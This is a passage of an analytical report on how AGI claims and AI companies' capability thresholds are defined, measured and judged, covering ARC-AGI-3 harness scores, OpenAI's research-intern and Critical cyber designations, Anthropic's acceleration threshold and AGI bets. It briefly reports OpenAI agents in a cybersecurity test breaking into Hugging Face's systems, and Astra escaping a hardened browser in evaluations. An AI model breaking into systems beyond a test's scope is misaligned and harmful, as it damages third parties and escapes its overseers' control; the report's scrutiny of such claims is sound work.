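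The early AGI researchers do not agree with each other either. Joscha Bach, another pioneer, says a truly intelligent system should learn from far less text than today's models need. Goertzel has used Astra and says it only does faster what he could do himself, and lacks a creative spark. The word "general" does not imply efficient learning or creativity, and Agüera y Arcas thinks people now confuse generality with superhuman ability. There was probably never a single original standard to abandon, although OpenAI had its own.

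### ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's two scores

Brockman boasted about Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the third generation of the benchmark that François Chollet introduced in 2019. This benchmark comes closer than most to testing the flexibility that Quattrociocchi and colleagues ask for. A player enters an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions and must explore it, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it.

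ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses, programs that supply a model's prompts, memory and tools. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model receives all the information it needs to solve the game, but it can carry forward only the thinking it writes in its notes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that Astra can keep using earlier work.

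| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (rounded cost) | Provider Adapter (rounded cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

Astra did better and cost less with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Much of its difficulty in the Standard harness evidently came from losing track of its earlier thinking rather than from the games themselves.

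Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things, and the Standard score is the right one for comparing models. Many reports, including one from The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The Next Web corrected itself in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, giving the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

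OpenAI had argued for the other approach before Astra became a product. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, reports that Sol scored much higher when it could keep its reasoning and compress old context. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI's case has some merit, because the people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and any developer can use the features in the adapter.

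Whether memory of this kind should count towards AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system remembers by changing its weights or by writing on a scratchpad. Hendrycks and his co-authors took nearly the opposite view in 2025, and regarded very long contexts as a way to mask an inability to form memories.

The 99.9% figure is a poor basis for declaring AGI even if the adapter is fair. Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, from 30.2% to clearing every level. If a near-perfect score in a favourable harness were enough, Opus 5 would have an equal claim to AGI, but it was not the model Huang was celebrating. OpenAI also chose the most flattering number. Its draft for journalists gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, but the published post gave 99.99%, slightly above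 the best result in ARC Prize's table.

### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize foundation called Astra "the best model we've ever tested" in a statement that OpenAI included in its launch post. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could solve the games, and it reported that this expectation had been wrong.

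ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop said that the evidence for calling it AGI was lacking. ARC Prize had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI, so it was not raising the bar after the fact. Its definition requires a system to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and the benchmark covers a narrow sample of such skills. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which is rarely true of a job or a conversation.

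ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, which makes solving the benchmark a necessary condition for AGI. Astra scored 62.7%, so it has not yet met that condition.

ARC Prize designs each new benchmark around what current systems cannot do, and is already considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself. This is a sensible way to direct research, but it means that its benchmark series can only show that AGI has not arrived, unless ARC Prize says in advance which result would be enough to show that it has.

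### Astra and older tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which is associated with the research community's AGI conference and journal, compared the available results for Astra with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It took this approach because, as its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes, neither Huang in September nor Brockman had specified a definition, test or threshold, and no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

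Proposed tests for AGI include Turing's imitation game, the coffee test (a machine enters a stranger's home and makes coffee), a test in which a robot takes a university course, Nils Nilsson's employment test (a machine does the jobs that people are paid for), and the Marcus–Brundage tasks. Others measure how well a system adapts to computer-generated environments, or how long a task it can complete on its own.

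For both the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it. This test is now hard to apply, because the designers of a large neural network cannot fully explain most of what it produces. Anyone applying the test would have to decide whether every answer therefore passes. Astra cannot attempt the coffee test without a robot body, so anyone who considers that test necessary for AGI would conclude that Astra has not achieved it.

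The comparison also guards against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society points out that abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. This matters for any definition that requires generality, because a company could otherwise combine the abilities of a hundred specialised programs and call the total AGI.

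Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general". He was also confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He may well be right about Astra, but that is a very strict standard for AGI. A system could outperform people at most paid work, as the Charter requires, and still fail at something an eight-year-old finds easy.

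### Why the disagreement has grown

In 2010, it hardly mattered whether AGI meant open-ended conversation, most paid work or learning any skill as efficiently as a person, because no machine came close to any of these. By 2026, whether AGI had arrived depended on the definition. Agüera y Arcas thinks that language models were AGI from the start, and Chen and colleagues think that current ones are. OpenAI had not shown that Astra met the definition in its Charter, and ARC Prize wanted more evidence.

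Further progress will probably make these disputes worse at first, since each new model may meet some definitions of AGI and not others. The disputes should fade only when a system meets the strictest definitions in use, provided that nobody adds a stricter one.

Johnson does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, "because there is no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" to judge it by. But the lack of a stable definition is a reason to withhold a verdict either way. Anyone who wants to reach one has to pick a definition first. Under the Charter's definition, the useful next step would be to compare Astra with paid professionals across a broad sample of occupations chosen by someone other than OpenAI.

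## Capability thresholds that AI companies set and judge themselves

Greg Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" without applying OpenAI's own definition of AGI. For some narrower capabilities, however, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic set written thresholds in advance and later announced whether they had reached them. The companies judged the results themselves, mostly from evidence that outsiders could not see. Some thresholds are research goals, while others are safety thresholds that require the company to take precautions and can delay its products.

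### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, using hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the processors that run AI models), and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that the company might "totally fail". The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke of systems that could do AI research at the level of a research intern. Neither man specified which tasks the system would have to do or how often it would have to succeed.

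In March 2026, six months before the deadline, OpenAI had a more specific version of its goal. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days.

OpenAI declared the goal met on 6 September, "according to our measurements". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The task length matches the one from March, so OpenAI did not invent it after the event. But the new definition replaces "autonomous" with "under human direction" and no longer mentions hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Human interns also work under direction, so the new wording is a fair reading of "intern", though not of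 "autonomous".

The published evidence is weaker than the announcement. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successfully completed agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition allows for human direction, but OpenAI acknowledges that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so tasks that would take a person a few days probably needed even more help. The most direct evidence would be the success rate for those longer tasks, along with the amount of help the agents received.

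OpenAI used an AI agent to classify which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Its researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and presumably favoured ones they expected an agent to manage. An intern's supervisor does the same to some extent, but the success rate may be a poor guide to how agents would do on a typical intern's project.

Much of the other evidence is about how heavily researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI notes that they had much more computing power.

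In July, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had used a different standard, telling The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. This is closer to what the goal's name suggests, but it is one employee's preference, and he might prefer a fast, cheap assistant even if it could not finish an intern's project. OpenAI could test the comparison by giving interns and agents the same projects and the same amount of supervision.

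Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI's claim to have built such an intern is plausible under the September definition. The October 2025 wording is too vague for a firm verdict, because a "research intern" could be a student who needs daily help or one who produces a publishable paper over a summer.

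### How OpenAI worded the Critical level

OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Since its first version (OpenAI, 2023), the policy has had a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches by meeting either of two conditions. One concerns zero-day exploits, which are attacks that use flaws unknown to the software's makers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) changed that condition and the consequences of reaching the level.

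| Part of the rule | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-day exploits of all severity levels, without human intervention | "across all software projects" | "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal | Sufficient for Critical | Sufficient for Critical |
| Further development | Only if the risk after safeguards is "high" or lower | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard |
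| Release | Only if the risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

Read literally, the 2023 zero-day condition was almost impossible to meet, because a model that failed on a single obscure program would fall short. The revision made it easier for a model to count as Critical, which made the policy stricter in this respect. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* still called the new threshold "extremely high". Less than a year and a half after the revision, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached it.

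The consequences of reaching a threshold became more flexible. OpenAI's 2023 limit for release was "medium" risk after safeguards, so the company could already release a dangerous model if safeguards reduced the risk enough. Fortune (2025) therefore slightly overstates the change when it reports that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model of more than "medium" risk. But in 2023 "medium" had a written definition for each kind of risk, whereas the later standard, "sufficiently minimize", leaves more to judgement. A group of OpenAI's own safety leaders makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

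In 2025, OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra had no part in this, but the incident led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its decisions about Astra followed in quick succession:

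- On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.
- On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company's largest planned training run of this kind was on hold.
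- On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large run for future versions of Astra.
- On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the company's first Critical model. The launch followed two days later.

In the results published on 1 September, Astra scored 100% on a test of developing exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

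These examples do not quite show that the model met the written condition, which requires exploits of all severity levels in "many" critical systems. OpenAI also paraphrased "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step", which is a little less demanding. However, the framework allows holistic judgement, and it makes sense for a company to treat a model as dangerous before proving that it meets every part of the definition.

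It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its rule about halting development. The 2025 framework set no standard for safeguards at the Critical level, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), yet some work on Astra continued. OpenAI could reply that its new security requirements were the missing standard, or that the rule did not apply until it had made a final determination. Neither reply is unreasonable, but outsiders have no earlier text to check the new requirements against.

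The restrictions on Astra slowed OpenAI's research less than the word "pause" suggests. OpenAI reports that in the week after 7 August, its GPU allocation for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Its allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

### Anthropic's twofold acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. To apply it, Anthropic has to estimate how much faster capabilities are improving than before, and how much of the speedup comes from AI rather than from extra computing power or people's new ideas.

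METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, made the best independent attempt at such an estimate. Anthropic invited it to review internal data and interview staff between August and October 2026. The Argentine newspaper Diario Popular reported the main results in *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, METR found that capabilities had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

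A rough calculation suggests that this falls short of the threshold. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it has raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, since 0.8 × 0.9 is 0.72. The ends of METR's interval give 1.4 and 2.4, so AI could have doubled the pace, but the central estimate is lower. The true uncertainty is wider, because the 80% figure is very uncertain.

METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look faster.

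Asking employees how much AI speeds them up would be simpler but probably less accurate. In informal polls on Slack, some Anthropic staff estimated a speed-up as high as twelvefold. In an earlier study, METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI. The median answers were a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work, and METR saw tentative reasons to think even these were too high. The forum commenter wunan doubts the self-reported gains in one of Anthropic's system cards (documents that describe a model's tests and risks) because people in another METR study overestimated how much AI helped them.

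### Why leading 26% of the work is not a doubling

In September, Anthropic published a different in-house measure. On this measure, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic rated none of the work as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, 2026, *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*).

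This index measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. If the 26% were a share of researchers' time, and Claude did that part instantly and without supervision, the other 74% would still take as long as before. Research would then go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Doubling the pace this way would require Claude to do the work that takes up half of researchers' time.

Research could also double in speed without Claude leading any of it, if Claude's help halved the time people needed for every task. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use its models as assistants, which may explain how METR could estimate an effect larger than 1.35. But faster work does not always produce faster progress. OpenAI points out in its report that the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck, and that computing power can also limit progress.

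### A threshold met by future models

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, and had warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. Zinner reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

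Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The second is a forecast, so anyone who later cites November 2026 as the date when AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research will be claiming more than Anthropic did. A forecast is a sensible reason to take precautions early, but nobody can tell whether this one was right until the future models exist.

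### Changing the consequence instead of the threshold

A company can change what a threshold means in practice without rewording it, by changing what the company has promised to do when a model reaches it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, weakened an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Someone who checked only whether Anthropic had applied its thresholds honestly would miss this change.

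Anthropic does make some of its revisions easy to follow. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives former safety goals with their original wording, target dates and outcomes. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report such weaknesses. It gave itself until January 2027 and declared the goal met in October 2026. Anthropic was the judge, but readers can compare the result with the goal and see that the goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the bug bounties used for the comparison tested safeguards against biological ones.

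The effects of the acceleration threshold are less clear. At the end of November, Anthropic postponed training its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei called this a proactive step and said no incident had prompted it. He does not seem to have presented it as a consequence of the threshold, so it shows that Anthropic was willing to delay training but not that its policy required a delay.

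### Incentives to declare a threshold met or unmet

A company usually benefits from announcing that it has reached a research goal. Declaring the intern goal met helped OpenAI show that it was on schedule for 2028, and did not commit it to new precautions. A safety threshold creates the opposite incentive, because reaching it can raise costs and slow development. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, and it held back parts of Astra's development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

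One might therefore expect companies to declare research goals met too early and safety thresholds met too late. The intern claim fits the first expectation reasonably well, but both companies declared safety thresholds met on evidence that fell somewhat short of the wording, which goes against the second.

Caution is one explanation, but there are less flattering ones. A model that is too good at hacking for general use sounds impressive to customers and investors. A company selling shares also has reason to disclose a risk early, because shareholders may sue if it leaves one out. Both companies were also asking for regulation. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published its claim about the intern at the same time as Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Evidence of rapid progress supports the case for such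 measures.

The declarations were also easier to make because reaching a threshold didn't mean stopping. OpenAI released Astra, with limits on its cyber capabilities, two days after classifying it as Critical. If OpenAI had promised not to release any Critical model, it would have had a much stronger reason to find that Astra fell just short. Strict consequences may therefore make a company less honest about whether a model has reached a threshold, unless someone else judges.

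### What outside evaluators could verify

Outsiders could check the Critical designation most easily, because they can test whether an exploit works. The makers of the affected software can confirm that the flaws Astra found were real and previously unknown. Independent testers could try the unrestricted model on a larger set of hardened systems and record every time a person stepped in. OpenAI said on 7 August that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra. Testers would find it harder to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, because the phrase does not specify a number.

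Evaluators would need OpenAI's internal records to check the intern claim. They could draw a random sample of tasks lasting a few days, including failures and uncertain cases, and have outside researchers judge the results without knowing which ones an agent produced.

The acceleration threshold is the hardest to verify, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Public data can show a change of pace but not its cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People, rather than AI, may deserve most of the credit for that new technique. Anthropic could get better evidence by randomly assigning some projects to teams without AI tools, but this would be costly and might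 miss benefits that spread between projects.

METR's review shows how much access outsiders can get, and the limits of that access. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. But Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. His argument is serious, since METR was worried about that kind of acceleration, but removing the evidence still means that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

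Amodei now wants laws that would give evaluators the same access as employees and let regulators block training or deployment. He also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's computing records could check whether the company had waited 14 days much more easily than whether AI had doubled the pace of its research.

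## Forecasting questions and bets with terms fixed in advance

A company that judges whether it has met its own threshold can interpret the wording after seeing the results. Forecasting websites and people who bet on AI try to prevent this by writing resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a forecast was correct or who won a bet, before anyone knows the answer. These criteria usually settle the outcome, but the outcome doesn't always depend on the ability they were meant to test.

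### Metaculus and "weakly general" AI

In January 2020 a user listed as Anthony posted a question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, defines AGI as a single system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
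2. Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", in which the reader has to work out what "it" is.
3. Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. The training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
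4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its exam answers or describe what is happening in the game. This rules out four specialised programs joined together. A public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers is enough to resolve the question. If people disagree about the result, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

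The question is now titled "weakly general AI". The new title is better, because under the old one people could have announced that AGI had arrived when a system passed an exam and finished a video game.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, wrote that only the Atari game was left. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. But the question requires a single model to do all of these tasks, and he named three. A newer model could probably do all three, but someone would have to demonstrate it.

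Two of these requirements have also become harder to check. The Loebner Prize has not run since 2019, although the wording allows a similar test, such as the one GPT-4.5 passed in San Diego. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is a bigger problem, because old exams are widely available online and AI companies rarely disclose in detail what they train on. A strict judge could therefore reject almost any current model without learning whether it can do the mathematics.

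*Montezuma's Revenge* is difficult for learning programs because a player must make long sequences of moves before earning any points. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's adapter, suggests that it could work out the rules of *Montezuma's Revenge*. But unlike those games, *Montezuma's Revenge* keeps running while the player decides what to do. AI companies also have little commercial reason to try a game from the 1980s.

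Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a 30-minute limit for learning the game. In November 2025 its forecasters expected an AI to do this by April 2026, about eighteen months before the date they gave for weakly general AI. Different people answered the two questions, but one reason for the gap may be that a specialised program could learn the game without being able to do any of the other tasks required for weakly general AI.

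### Why the median date moved

The table shows the median forecast for the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) at four points in time. The last row comes from the website's list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026.

| When | Median date | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | about 32 months |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | about 20 months |
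| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | about 24 months |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | about 25 months |

The median forecast date on Metaculus shifted six months earlier in the first half of 2025 and returned to its starting point by October. It then moved later still, and in July 2026 it was sixteen months later than in August 2025, although AI systems had improved a great deal in between.

Simple arithmetic can account for this shift without any increase in pessimism. In August 2025 the forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would qualify by 9 January 2026, and a 75% chance by 5 June 2030. No system had qualified by July 2026, so even a forecaster who had learned nothing else would have had to rule out the dates that had passed. Interpolation between the published figures puts about 36% of the probability on those dates. Half of the remaining 64% is 32%, so the new median should fall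 where the old forecast reached 68%, between late 2028 and the middle of 2029, depending on how the probability was spread. The actual median was a little earlier, so if anything the forecasters had become slightly more optimistic.

The date is also a forecast of when somebody will demonstrate a system that meets these particular terms. For example, one trader on Manifold, a website where people bet with play money, bet against *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified" requirement. The trader made no general claim about AI's progress.

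### Kurzweil against Kapor

In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. Mitch Kapor bet that none will, and Ray Kurzweil bet that one will. If Kapor wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. If Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

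The rules in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) are fairly general and leave the detailed procedure to a Turing Test Committee. The committee can deal with problems that nobody foresaw in 2002, but it also has a lot of influence over who wins. A test session must include at least three trials, and in each one judges interview the candidates and then vote. GPT-4.5's success with undergraduates therefore doesn't settle the bet.

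People could also argue about the deadline, since "by 2029" might mean the beginning or the end of that year. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) uses the end, and its forecasters gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance in September 2025. Two months earlier, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him a 60% chance. That market resolves in his favour only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, so some traders may have doubted that anyone would organise the official test in time.

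Kurzweil could have claimed victory in 2014, when the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the Turing test. *Kurzweil does not accept victory* (2014) records that he declined and referred readers to the rules he had agreed with Kapor. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he also posted a transcript of the chatbot's conversation and expected a long period of dubious claims. He was much stricter here than when he graded his predictions for 2009. Claiming victory with such a poor chatbot would have been embarrassing, but he was probably also stricter because he had written the terms with an opponent who could object.

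### Marcus against Brundage

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out ten tasks on 30 December 2024:

- *Ordinary adults* can do four of them: follow a new film, follow a new novel, write a short biography or obituary without inventing facts, and learn a new video game within hours.
- *Experts* can do two: write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description.
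- *The most proficient people* can do the other four: write a Pulitzer-quality book, write an Oscar-quality screenplay, make a Nobel-quality discovery, and convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Miles Brundage wins the bet if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Even if AI can do all six of the easier tasks, it must also do two of the four hardest, including at least one that involves writing a book, writing a screenplay or making a discovery.

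Gary Marcus staked $2,000 and Miles Brundage $20,000. At those odds, Brundage would have to be about 91% confident of winning to expect to break even. But both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charity. In January 2025, a group of 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

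A panel that both men accept will decide the bet, and may take months. The judges are to ask whether each task was technically feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They should not count a task as failed just because nobody attempted it, perhaps for lack of commercial potential. A similar clause would have helped with *Montezuma's Revenge*. But such a clause requires the judges to estimate the result of an experiment nobody has run, which leaves more room for disagreement than an actual demonstration.

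Marcus and Brundage have already softened one task. It originally required an AI to formalise "arbitrary" proofs, wording that the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about. The clarified version requires success on all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The proofs may use only results that are already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that can be traced back to them within a limited number of extra pages, though Marcus and Brundage had not yet set that limit. Both accepted the change and published it, so it is clear which version applies. Astra's help in formalising OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to this task, but it covered only one proof.

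*2025 in AI predictions* also records an interim forecast by Marcus that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. The bet differs slightly because it allows some tailoring to each task and rules out only using ten completely separate systems.

In September 2026 Marcus cited the ten tasks against Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived. The terms give his argument limited support, because Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. They did not agree that fewer would show its absence, and many people with general intelligence have never written a Pulitzer-quality book.

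### An AI gold medal in mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for high school students, with six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any IMO from 2022 to 2025.

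Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) proposed that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had, and a doubling is one bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% against Yudkowsky's 84%, a ratio of only 1.1. Christiano at first suggested that observers who trusted both men equally should adjust the weight they gave each by these ratios. He later agreed this was unreasonable, because neither had thought very carefully about the question.

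The terms were less firm than the odds, because Christiano was predicting whether an AI built before the contest could win gold under its time limits, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano tried to settle this before the July 2025 contest in a comment on Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Traders then put the chance at 45%. He wrote that he would accept a late-2025 attempt if Yudkowsky claimed one, but that he would have given that version a 10% chance.

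In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five problems. The results fitted Christiano's rules well:

- *Score.* He allowed no partial credit, and five complete solutions were just enough for gold, as Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports.
- *Time and format.* He accepted written proofs and set a limit of four and a half hours a day. OpenAI reported, in a statement that *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces, that its model had worked within the two sessions without tools or internet access and had written its proofs in ordinary language.
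- *Grading.* He was willing to accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.
- *No changes after seeing the problems.* Outsiders could not check this. Christiano had said he would give companies the benefit of the doubt if they made the attempt within a week of the contest and nothing suggested that they had adjusted the system after a failure.

There was no independent judge. The Manifold market would resolve if either man acknowledged a success, and it resolved in Yudkowsky's favour after Christiano confirmed the result. Christiano's concession is unusually good evidence that the terms were met, because he had an incentive to dispute it. The hardest problem was not solved, which fits the 4% chance Christiano had given it.

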